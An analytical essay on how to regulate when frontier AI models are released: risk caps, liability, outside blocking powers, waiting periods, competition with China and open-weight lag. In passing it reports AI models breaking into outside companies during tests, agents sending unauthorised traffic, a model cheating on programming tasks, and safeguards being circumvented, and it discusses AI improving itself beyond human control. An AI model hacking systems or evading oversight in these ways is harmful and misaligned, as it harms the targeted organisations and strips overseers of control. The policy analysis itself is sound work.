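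The estimates are an even bigger problem. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that people should examine the assumptions behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophic risk. Even the project's leader relies on judgement for the simpler question of whether AI will be able to do the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) puts the chance at about 50% and calls this a personal guess.

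Assessors would therefore disagree, and the rule for combining their estimates could decide whether a model passes. If three assessors estimate a model's risk at 0.2%, 1% and 6%, the median is 1% and the average is 2.4%. Under a cap of 2%, the model passes if the rule uses the median but fails if it uses the average. The officials who set the cap would have some control over timing, but the people who choose the assessors and the formula would have most of it.

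A cap also doesn't account for benefits, which AIGI considers too hard to estimate well enough at present for reasonable comparisons. The cap would treat a model that might speed up cancer research the same as one that writes better advertisements.

### Payment after the harm

Under liability, the developer alone decides when to release a model and pays later for any harm it is held liable for. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, argues that liability works better when companies know more about the danger than officials do, while regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI fits both cases, since developers know the most about the danger but could cause more damage than they can pay for.

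Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and another month of testing would remove the danger. That month is worth $20 billion to the public. A company worth $2 trillion can't lose more than $2 trillion, so the month saves it at most $4 billion in expected payments. If waiting would cost $5 billion in profit, the company releases the model now.

Amodei thinks companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but he also wants regulation because liability alone won't ensure safety. Under his standard, a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing for a disaster that nobody foresaw, while under strict liability it would still have to pay.

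The cost of harm could be estimated before anything goes wrong. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Daniel Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Pricing these risks would not by itself delay any release. If the law also made insurance compulsory, an insurer could stop a release by refusing cover, and would have more control over timing than many of the regulators in these proposals.

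### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that people control a system only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping still helps, and if they are held accountable for failing to do so. In AI, they argue, companies can build systems and evaluators can check them, but nobody outside the companies has the authority to order a stop.

Under one proposal, every organisation that builds or uses frontier AI would answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer would include a named person, a date, a number, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. This would make it easier to spot empty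 promises such as "Our board takes safety seriously", which contains none of these details.

The proposal has three steps. First, a company would publish who holds each power, how long a model took to build, how long independent checking took, and what checks it must complete before the next major step. Second, a contract would give an outside supervisor the authority to stop certain training runs, releases and uses of AI agents. It would take effect only once enough companies had signed, so that no company would have to slow down alone. Third, legislation would eventually make the arrangement binding.

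The comparison of building time with checking time is the most original part. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until July. If a company needs two months to understand a warning sign inside its own systems, a supervisor with two weeks for a review will probably miss some warning signs.

But the proposal still gives an outsider control of the pace. It says that nothing in it asks anyone to slow down, and this is true of the publication step, where a company could publish alarming answers and launch on schedule. Once the contract applies, however, no company may take the next major step until the reviewers have finished, and the company can't set them a deadline. That could give the supervisor more control over timing than a government agency with a 30-day deadline. The proposal calls for short emergency stops,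 fast appeals and published reasons, but leaves the details for later. A contract that takes effect when enough rivals sign would also closely resemble the joint delays that worry antitrust lawyers.

Naming individuals could make the blame problem worse. An executive who expects to be named if a model causes a disaster may delay sound models, like the official in the calculation. The proposed remedy is to judge whether the person considered the evidence properly, whatever the outcome. An angry public may not respect that distinction, even if a careful reviewer might.

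Their historical evidence is also thin. They list fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and report that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But they acknowledge choosing the examples to illustrate their principles, and they don't compare them with single rules that never developed further. They also claim that checks in science, banking, aviation and medicine didn't slow production, but peer review routinely delays scientific papers by months, and quarantine, which is on their list, made ships wait forty days. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

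The contract's proponents acknowledge its main weakness: a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work to another country. They conclude that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. A government would then control the timing after all, though it could learn from experience with the contract which kinds of stop had worked.

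## What does delaying a public release leave unchanged?

A rule that only delays public releases covers one use of a new model. During the delay, the developer can still use the model for its own work, and developers in other countries can continue their own work. Someone may also publish the weights of a similar model.

### The model at work inside the company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to Scientific American, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. More code doesn't always mean more progress, but METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which suggests that Claude's help matters.

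Suppose a regulator makes a company hold back a finished model for six months, but the company uses the model internally and its research goes 50% faster. In those six months, the company will do research that would have taken nine months without the model. The delay protects the public from that model for a while, but it doesn't stop the company from getting most of the way to a stronger one.

Models can also do harm before release. The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious case of 2026, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several others that happened during testing. In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. It guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Meta's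 Muse hacked another company because a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

A later launch date would not have prevented any of these break-ins, because the developers or their contractors were running the models themselves. Longer testing could even make such accidents more likely if the test environments are badly isolated.

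### A wait before the model helps build its successor

A waiting period restricts internal use directly by temporarily keeping a new model out of research on its successors. Anthropic's own waiting period lasts 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require one for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". It would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could then lengthen it substantially.

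Both versions are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to do this without human involvement or understanding, and that no company should let it do so. He argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

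Safety work is exempt from both. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that safety work at Anthropic can begin as soon as the company approves a model for internal use. Safety researchers therefore get the best available model before capability researchers do. But the two kinds of work overlap. Stopping a model from cheating on programming tasks makes it more honest and also a better programmer.

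The wait sets a company back by fewer days than it lasts, because research continues with the previous model. If research goes k times faster with the new model, a wait of W days sets the company back by W × (1 − 1/k) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Time lost to a 14-day wait | To a 60-day wait | To a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
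| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore has the most effect when each new model is a large improvement on the last, the situation that worries Amodei. It has less effect if a company would have spent part of the time checking the model anyway. If Anthropic takes ten days to approve a model for internal use, a 14-day wait adds only four days.

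### Is the wait long enough, and who would check?

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He makes two assumptions, both of which he calls optimistic, that AI would need six more generations to pass beyond human control and that all progress would stop during each wait. Anthropic's rule would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation gives 360 to 540 days for the proposed law. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks even the law's waits would let the industry move "too fast".

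Amodei admits that 14 days is much less than he wants from the law. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but it would still be worth having if the danger is as great as Häggström believes.

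A 90-day wait could seriously restrict a company that updates its models as often as Anthropic updated Fable in 2026. Those releases came 84 and 69 days apart. If training had finished at the same intervals, and each version had counted as significantly more capable, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would each have had a fully trained successor before their own waits ended. But if the law exempted modest updates, companies could keep improving their models in small steps without waiting.

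To check compliance, an outsider would need to know when training ended, which employees and software agents had used the model since then, and what they had used it for. An evaluator could get the first two from computer logs, and so could quickly spot a new model working on a research team's code soon after training ended. To judge whether that work counts as safety research, the evaluator would have to read it. Companies may not let even embedded evaluators do that, because it could reveal plans for future models, which are among the things companies most want to keep secret.

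The rule would also have to cover copies of a model that a company saves during training. Otherwise the company could use a nearly finished model before the 14 or 90 days began.

### How much does China learn from American releases?

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, argued that a slowdown by American companies is more compatible with keeping the American lead over Chinese developers than most people think.

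The argument starts from the current gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. ChinaTalk uses six to seven months, though its writer would add about two more because Epoch doesn't count the time American companies keep models in-house before release.

ChinaTalk then estimates how far behind China would be without American models to learn from, relying on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.

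IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes how distillation raised a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, using 800,000 examples produced by the company's strongest model.

Followers have other advantages. They can buy training data for much less a few months after the leaders did, copy methods the leaders have already proved, and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

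Delaying public releases may hardly change the gap between American and Chinese models. If American companies hold each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers have to wait six months longer to learn from it. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap, which includes unreleased models, might even widen.

As a simplified example, suppose an American company finishes a model at month 0. Chinese developers match it either 6.5 months after its release, by learning from it, or at month 13, by working independently, whichever comes first.

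| American release | Chinese developers match it | American lead in public models |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 6.5 | 6.5 months |
| Month 1 | Month 7.5 | 6.5 months |
| Month 6 | Month 12.5 | 6.5 months |
| Month 9 | Month 13 | 4 months |
| Month 13 | Month 13 | None |

A delay of up to six and a half months holds back Chinese developers for as long as it holds back American customers. Each additional month shortens the public lead by a month. A 30-day or 90-day review is well below that threshold.

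### What ChinaTalk's argument depends on

The example assumes that every leading American company waits. If one of them releases a comparable model, Chinese developers can learn from that model instead. A voluntary delay by a single company would therefore set Chinese developers back very little.

It also assumes that followers can learn only after a release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that knowing something is possible can be enough to make rivals attempt it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, competitors still learned what such a model could do.

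The 6.5-month estimate rests on scarce evidence and may already be out of date. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese developers would already be learning little from released models, so a release delay would deprive them of much less. They would also start from further behind.

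Events in November 2026 gave ChinaTalk's argument some support. The Chinese developer Z.ai missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. A new American rule restricting that access took effect on 19 November.

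These two pressures affect different stages of development. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the safeguards to slow the later training of interim models first, and the limits on computing power to mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. A release delay would resemble the safeguards more than the limits on computing power. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture.

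Chinese developers may also adapt. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing smaller model with a new design. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it difficult to overtake Claude. If more companies agree with him, withholding American models will slow them less.

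### "Every month counts"

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate of the gap. He says the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (quoted in Rodriguez, *China's AI runs on American chips*). House Speaker Mike Johnson argues that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge. Amodei also accepts a limit on slowing down. He wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

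These warnings mostly concern slower development. A company that delays a release still has the model, so it keeps its technical lead, but it may lose customers to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. According to Rodriguez, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

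It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how large a lead they wanted before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Anthropic has argued that export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Until those who want a larger lead say what size would be enough, they can oppose any delay, however short, on the grounds that the lead is still too small.

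### Beijing's response

The Chinese government has not taken up Amodei's call to slow down. The state newspaper China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Experts in Global Times, another state newspaper, described it as a way to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from Russian state media, repeats these views with approval. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei combined his call for restraint with a call for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

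Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's research on technology policy, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation. In her view, though, it doesn't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

China also has an approval system, which delayed chatbots in 2023. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the same system could handle a new threat such as AI hacking. China could therefore delay a dangerous model for its own reasons, without agreeing to an American plan.

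The US and China agreed to hold talks on AI. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026).

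Amodei welcomed the incident channel. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, but it does not commit either government to hold back a model. It also works only if both sides are willing to share bad news. Based on how China handled COVID-19, Trivium suggests that Beijing might respond to a major AI incident by closing itself off instead of explaining what had happened.

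### When anyone can download a similar model

Delaying a closed model protects people from a dangerous ability only until someone publishes an open-weight model that also has it. Epoch AI's average for 2026 puts open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gave a range of four to eight months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's estimate of three to six months in September and an Epoch comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. According to the same article, the gap could reach nine months because of the new restrictions on Chinese developers.

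These figures describe general ability, and the lag can be much shorter for a particular skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights 11 days later. But Tom's Hardware considers recent Chinese models especially disappointing in cybersecurity. A regulator that delays a model because it can hack needs to know the lag in hacking, which an average across many tests may not show.

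Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have a comparable model by the end of the year, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expects one by February 2027. By these forecasts, even if Anthropic had never released a public version, defenders might have had only roughly eight to ten months before a Chinese company could release a comparable model. If that model were open-weight, users could strip its safeguards, so it could be more dangerous than the filtered version of Mythos that Anthropic began selling in June.

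With open models four to seven months behind, the last several months of a year-long delay would protect no one, because anyone could already download a model with the same abilities. The protection might last somewhat longer if the delay also slowed the followers, as ChinaTalk expects. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing their best weights, and Trivium thinks a major security incident might persuade it to. Otherwise, a delay is useful mainly for work that people can finish in a few months, such as repairing widely used software. Old hospital equipment that is hard to update will still be vulnerable when the open model arrives.

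### Who pays for the delay?

Delaying a release makes people who would benefit from the model wait. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Holding back one model for two months would not delay every cure by two months, because scientists could keep using the previous model and new drugs would still need clinical trials. But if the new model is much better at research, even a short wait could matter to patients who have little time left.

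Developers also lose money when they delay a release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's postponed launches "costly delays".

A staged release gives some defenders an early start, but it can leave others worse off. A small hospital without early access to Mythos Preview had to rely on fixes that others made. Those fixes could also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. An organisation that takes weeks to install an update may therefore be in more danger after its supplier publishes the fix than before.

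The same gap can open between countries. When the US government cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June, foreign companies, including those in allied countries, lost a defensive tool. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that, according to reports that month, Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to carry out offensive hacking operations with AI. A government that depends on American models has reason to worry about both the cutoff and the hacking operations. Because no foreign official can switch off open Chinese models, it may turn to those instead.

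Release delays also widen the gap between AI developers and everyone else. If AI has doubled a company's pace of progress, holding its models back for six months leaves the public behind by what used to be a year of progress. Outside researchers can't study the unreleased models, and legislators have to write rules for systems they have never seen. Developers could narrow this gap in knowledge by publishing test results for their internal models, but they would still have the strongest models to themselves.

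## How would each arrangement handle the same model?

The release dates of 2026 are hard to compare because every model was different and outsiders rarely knew the original plan, so this section uses an invented example. A company finishes a model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 30. On day 20, a test shows that the model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. The repair takes 45 days, until day 65. A rival plans to release a comparable model on day 49.

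The company releases its model 19 days before the rival (49 − 30) if it keeps to its schedule, and 16 days after (65 − 49) if it finishes the repair first.

### When the test finds the danger

Under competition alone, the company can release the model as planned, finish the repair, or stop partway. If it released on day 48, it would still be first, with 28 of the 45 days of repair done. Once the rival has released, the company has lost its lead and further waiting costs it only sales, so it has less reason to cut the repair short. The most likely release dates are therefore day 48 and day 65, when the repair would be finished. A company that expects to pay for the damage from an attack would lean towards day 65. If its filters can reliably block hacking tasks, the company could release the model to most customers on day 30 with those tasks blocked.

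The public may gain less from the full repair than the 35-day delay suggests. If the rival releases an equally dangerous model unrepaired on day 49, the delay keeps the ability off the market for only 19 days. How much that matters depends on the attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends tracking when each kind of user can run a model, as well as when its developer announces it, offers it online and publishes its weights. If the rival followed the 11-day gap planned for Kimi K3, anyone could use its service on day 49 and download the weights on day 60. But Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, or specialised AI chips, so a lone criminal would struggle to run a similar model.

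Under a company pledge, the release date depends on how the exception is worded. A firm promise to pause until the safeguards are ready, like the one Anthropic has dropped, would mean a release on day 65. OpenAI's 2025 exception applies only after a rival has released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so the company could not use it before day 49. If it then took a week to confirm the facts and announce the change, it could release on day 56, with 36 days of repair done. The exception would save at most nine days. If the rival were due on day 31 instead, the company could release on day 38.

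Anthropic's February 2026 exception could remove the delay completely, because it applies when the company lacks a significant lead. A company only 19 days ahead could decide that its lead isn't significant and release on day 30. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the policy change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Under any of these pledges, the company itself judges whether the exception applies.

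Under an agreement that binds all companies to finish such repairs, the first company releases its model on day 65. Suppose the rival finishes its model on day 19, finds the same fault 20 days later and also needs 45 days to repair it. The rival then releases on day 84 (19 + 20 + 45), and the first company keeps its 19-day lead. If the rival's model has no such fault, the rival still releases on day 49, and the first company loses its lead despite the agreement.

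A company outside the agreement could also release on day 49, and outsiders cause a bigger problem over longer periods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) extends Gan's model of racing companies by adding a foreign rival that never slows down. Without this rival, the best common rule puts 0.06% of computing power into capability research, but following that rule would let the rival take the lead after about 13.6 months. With the rival racing, the best common share for capability research is 2.5%, and the probability of a catastrophe somewhere is still 57%. Putting 5% into capability research and 25% into safety research lowers that probability to 41%. A 35-day repair is far too short for the rival to overtake, but an agreement that lasts for years has to allow for such a rival.

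An evaluator who can publish but not block leaves the decision with the company, so the model could come out anywhere from day 30 to day 65. The date depends heavily on what the evaluator's contract lets it publish. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let evaluators publish their concerns freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information. An evaluator with that right might publish on day 23, a week before the earliest release date. The company would probably then wait until day 65, because if it released the model sooner and an attack followed, its customers and the courts would know that it had ignored a specific warning. If the evaluator has to stay silent until release, as Transluce does about OpenAI's internal models, the warning comes too late to affect the date.

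In the voluntary government review, officials have the model from day 0 to day 30. If trusted partners have it for the next 13 days, as with Gemini 4 Carbon, the public release is planned for day 43. The company could still release the unrepaired model that day, but few companies would risk it after the government's action against Fable 5.

The public release would probably come on day 65, provided that the partners can use the unrepaired model while the repair is under way. They would then have 35 days to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, instead of 13. If they get the model only after its repair, the public release moves to day 78 (65 + 13). A company that stays out of the review has the same choices as under competition alone, though officials may put pressure on it.

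Mandatory approval puts the decision in the hands of an agency, which has 60 days from day 0. The result depends on what happens to the clock during the repair:

- If the clock keeps running, it reaches 60 before the repair is complete, and the company releases on day 65.
- If it stops on day 20, the agency still has 40 days left when the repair ends, so release comes on day 105 (65 + 40).
- If the repaired model needs a completely new review, release comes on day 125 (65 + 60).

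The 40 extra days in the stopped-clock case may be useful, since somebody should check that the repair works. A law could set a separate ten-day limit for that check, and the model would then come out on day 75. If the law treats a missed deadline as approval and the agency does nothing, the company may release the unrepaired model on day 60.

The clock rule can also change which company releases first. The rival finished on day 19 and must wait until day 79, even if its model has no faults. The first company can release 14 days before the rival if the clock runs during the repair, but 26 days after it if the clock stops.

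### When nothing is wrong

Now suppose the model is harmless and passes every test. Under competition, the pledge, the agreement or the evaluator, the company can release it on day 30, as long as the testing fits into the company's own schedule. The voluntary review delays release by 13 days because of the partner period, or not at all if the National Security Agency decides early that the model's hacking ability is too weak to qualify. Mandatory approval delays release by 30 days if the approving agency uses its full 60 days.

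Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many models are dangerous. Suppose one in 20 is, and its developer would otherwise release it unrepaired on day 30. Mandatory approval then delays 19 harmless models by 30 days each, or 570 days in total, to keep one dangerous model off the market for 35 days. This is worthwhile only if the dangerous model would do more than 16 times as much harm per day as a harmless one does good (570 ÷ 35 = 16.3). If the voluntary review leads to the same repair, the figure is about seven (19 × 13 ÷ 35). A serious cyberattack could easily do that much harm. But if the developer would have held the model back anyway, mandatory approval still causes the 570 days of delay and prevents no harm.

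A false alarm delays release under some arrangements but not others. If a test wrongly flags the harmless model on day 20 and the company needs ten days to disprove the result, it can still release on day 30 in the arrangements without a review. Under an approval clock that stops for questions, the release moves from day 60 to day 70.

### When the test misses the danger

Suppose instead that the model is dangerous but every test before release misses the danger. The release dates are the same as for the harmless model. Someone outside the company finds the danger after three days of use, much as Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

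For a model released on day 30, the discovery comes on day 33 and the repair ends on day 78. Under competition alone, the company decides whether to switch the model off until the repair is finished. If it doesn't, the unrepaired model is on sale for 48 days. A pledge or an agreement helps only if it covers models already on sale, and an exception in the pledge could let the company switch the model back on once the rival's model arrives on day 49. An evaluator can warn the public on day 33, but publishing the details would also help attackers, so the evaluator should first warn the company privately.

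Mandatory approval does worse than one might expect, because the review postpones the exposure by a month without shortening it. The agency approves the model on day 60, someone finds the danger on day 63, and the repaired version is ready on day 108. If that version needs a new 60-day review, customers wait for it until day 168.

The partner period protects the public more. If the partners get the model on day 30 and one of them finds the danger on day 33, the public never receives the unrepaired version. This works only if the partners look for faults as hard as outsiders would.

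A second tester can also reduce the chance of missing a danger. If the company's test and a government test each miss one danger in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one danger in 25 gets past both. If the government repeats the company's test, the figure stays at one in five, so the second test needs to be different, as UK AISI's was for GPT-6 Astra.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Danger found on day 20 | Harmless model | Danger missed until three days after first outside use |
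|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | Company | Day 30 to 65 | Day 30 | On sale from day 30; company may withdraw it |
| Pledge with an exception | Company | Day 56 to 65, or day 30 under the broader exception | Day 30 | On sale from day 30; withdrawal depends on the pledge |
| Agreement binding all companies | Companies together | Day 65 | Day 30 | On sale from day 30; withdrawn until day 78 if the agreement covers models on sale |
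| Evaluator who can only publish | Company, under public pressure | Day 30 to 65 | Day 30 | On sale from day 30; evaluator can warn on day 33 |
| Voluntary 30-day review | Company, under government pressure | Day 65 to 78 | Day 30 to 43 | Partners find it on day 33; public release on day 78 |
| Mandatory approval, 60-day clock | Agency | Day 65, or 105 if the clock stops | Day 60 | On sale from day 60; withdrawn on day 63 if the law allows, until at least day 108 |

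### Embedded evaluators with a narrow blocking power

An evaluator learns about the danger early but can't stop the release, while an official with the power to block it may not hear in time. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would connect the two by requiring an evaluator to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's release, development or internal use.

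In the example, the evaluator reports by day 23 and the secretary issues a provisional order the same day. The order lapses after 45 days, on day 68, three days after the repair ends, though the company can ask the secretary to lift it sooner. If the repair takes longer, the secretary needs a final order, which requires written findings and lasts up to 90 days at a time. The secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift an order, so a company that applies on day 65 under a final order might wait until day 79.

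The company could complicate this by requesting a hearing on day 23. The secretary would have to decide by day 53, and the provisional order would lapse seven days later, on day 60. After that, only a final order could cover the last five days of the repair.

The combination doesn't delay a harmless model, because no deadline starts unless an evaluator or official sees a danger. If the tests miss the danger and the evaluator learns of it on day 33, its report is due by day 36, and an order issued then could last until day 81, three days after the repair would be complete on day 78. The evaluator identifies the fault early, and the blocking power prevents the company from choosing to release the model on day 30 or day 48.

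The power is narrow, though, because the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An attack that shut down one hospital's computers for a week might not qualify. The bill would also stop every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the June action against Fable 5 would have to meet the bill's conditions.

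Anthropic's draft bill sets a similar threshold but requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If an evaluator reported on day 23, the department would have seven days to apply and get a ruling. If that took ten days, the model would be on sale for three days before the ruling. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

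*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also drafted a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies. Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by late November, according to Tam's *United States*.

### An agreement with outside verification

Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, have proposed a different combination. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, they ask the leading companies to negotiate a joint limit on the pace of development and have third parties verify it. They want this to start immediately, but not as a substitute for new laws.

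In this example, the agreement needs the verifier because the first company can't otherwise see whether its rival will hold back an unrepaired model on day 49. If it waits to find out, it loses the chance to release first, so a suspicious company might break the agreement on day 48. An evaluator inside the rival could report after day 39 that the rival had found the fault and started its own repair. The first company could then wait until day 65 to release its model, expecting the rival's on day 84.

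The agreement sets a common rule for the companies, which an evaluator at a single company cannot do. It can also cover faults too small for the FRONTIER Act, such as the one that made OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But the companies would still need to satisfy antitrust law, and verification can't stop one of them from leaving. If the rival quits and announces that it will release its model unrepaired on day 49, the verifier can only tell the others. Keeping that model off the market would require the power to block releases, and even the FRONTIER Act would allow this only if the danger met its threshold.
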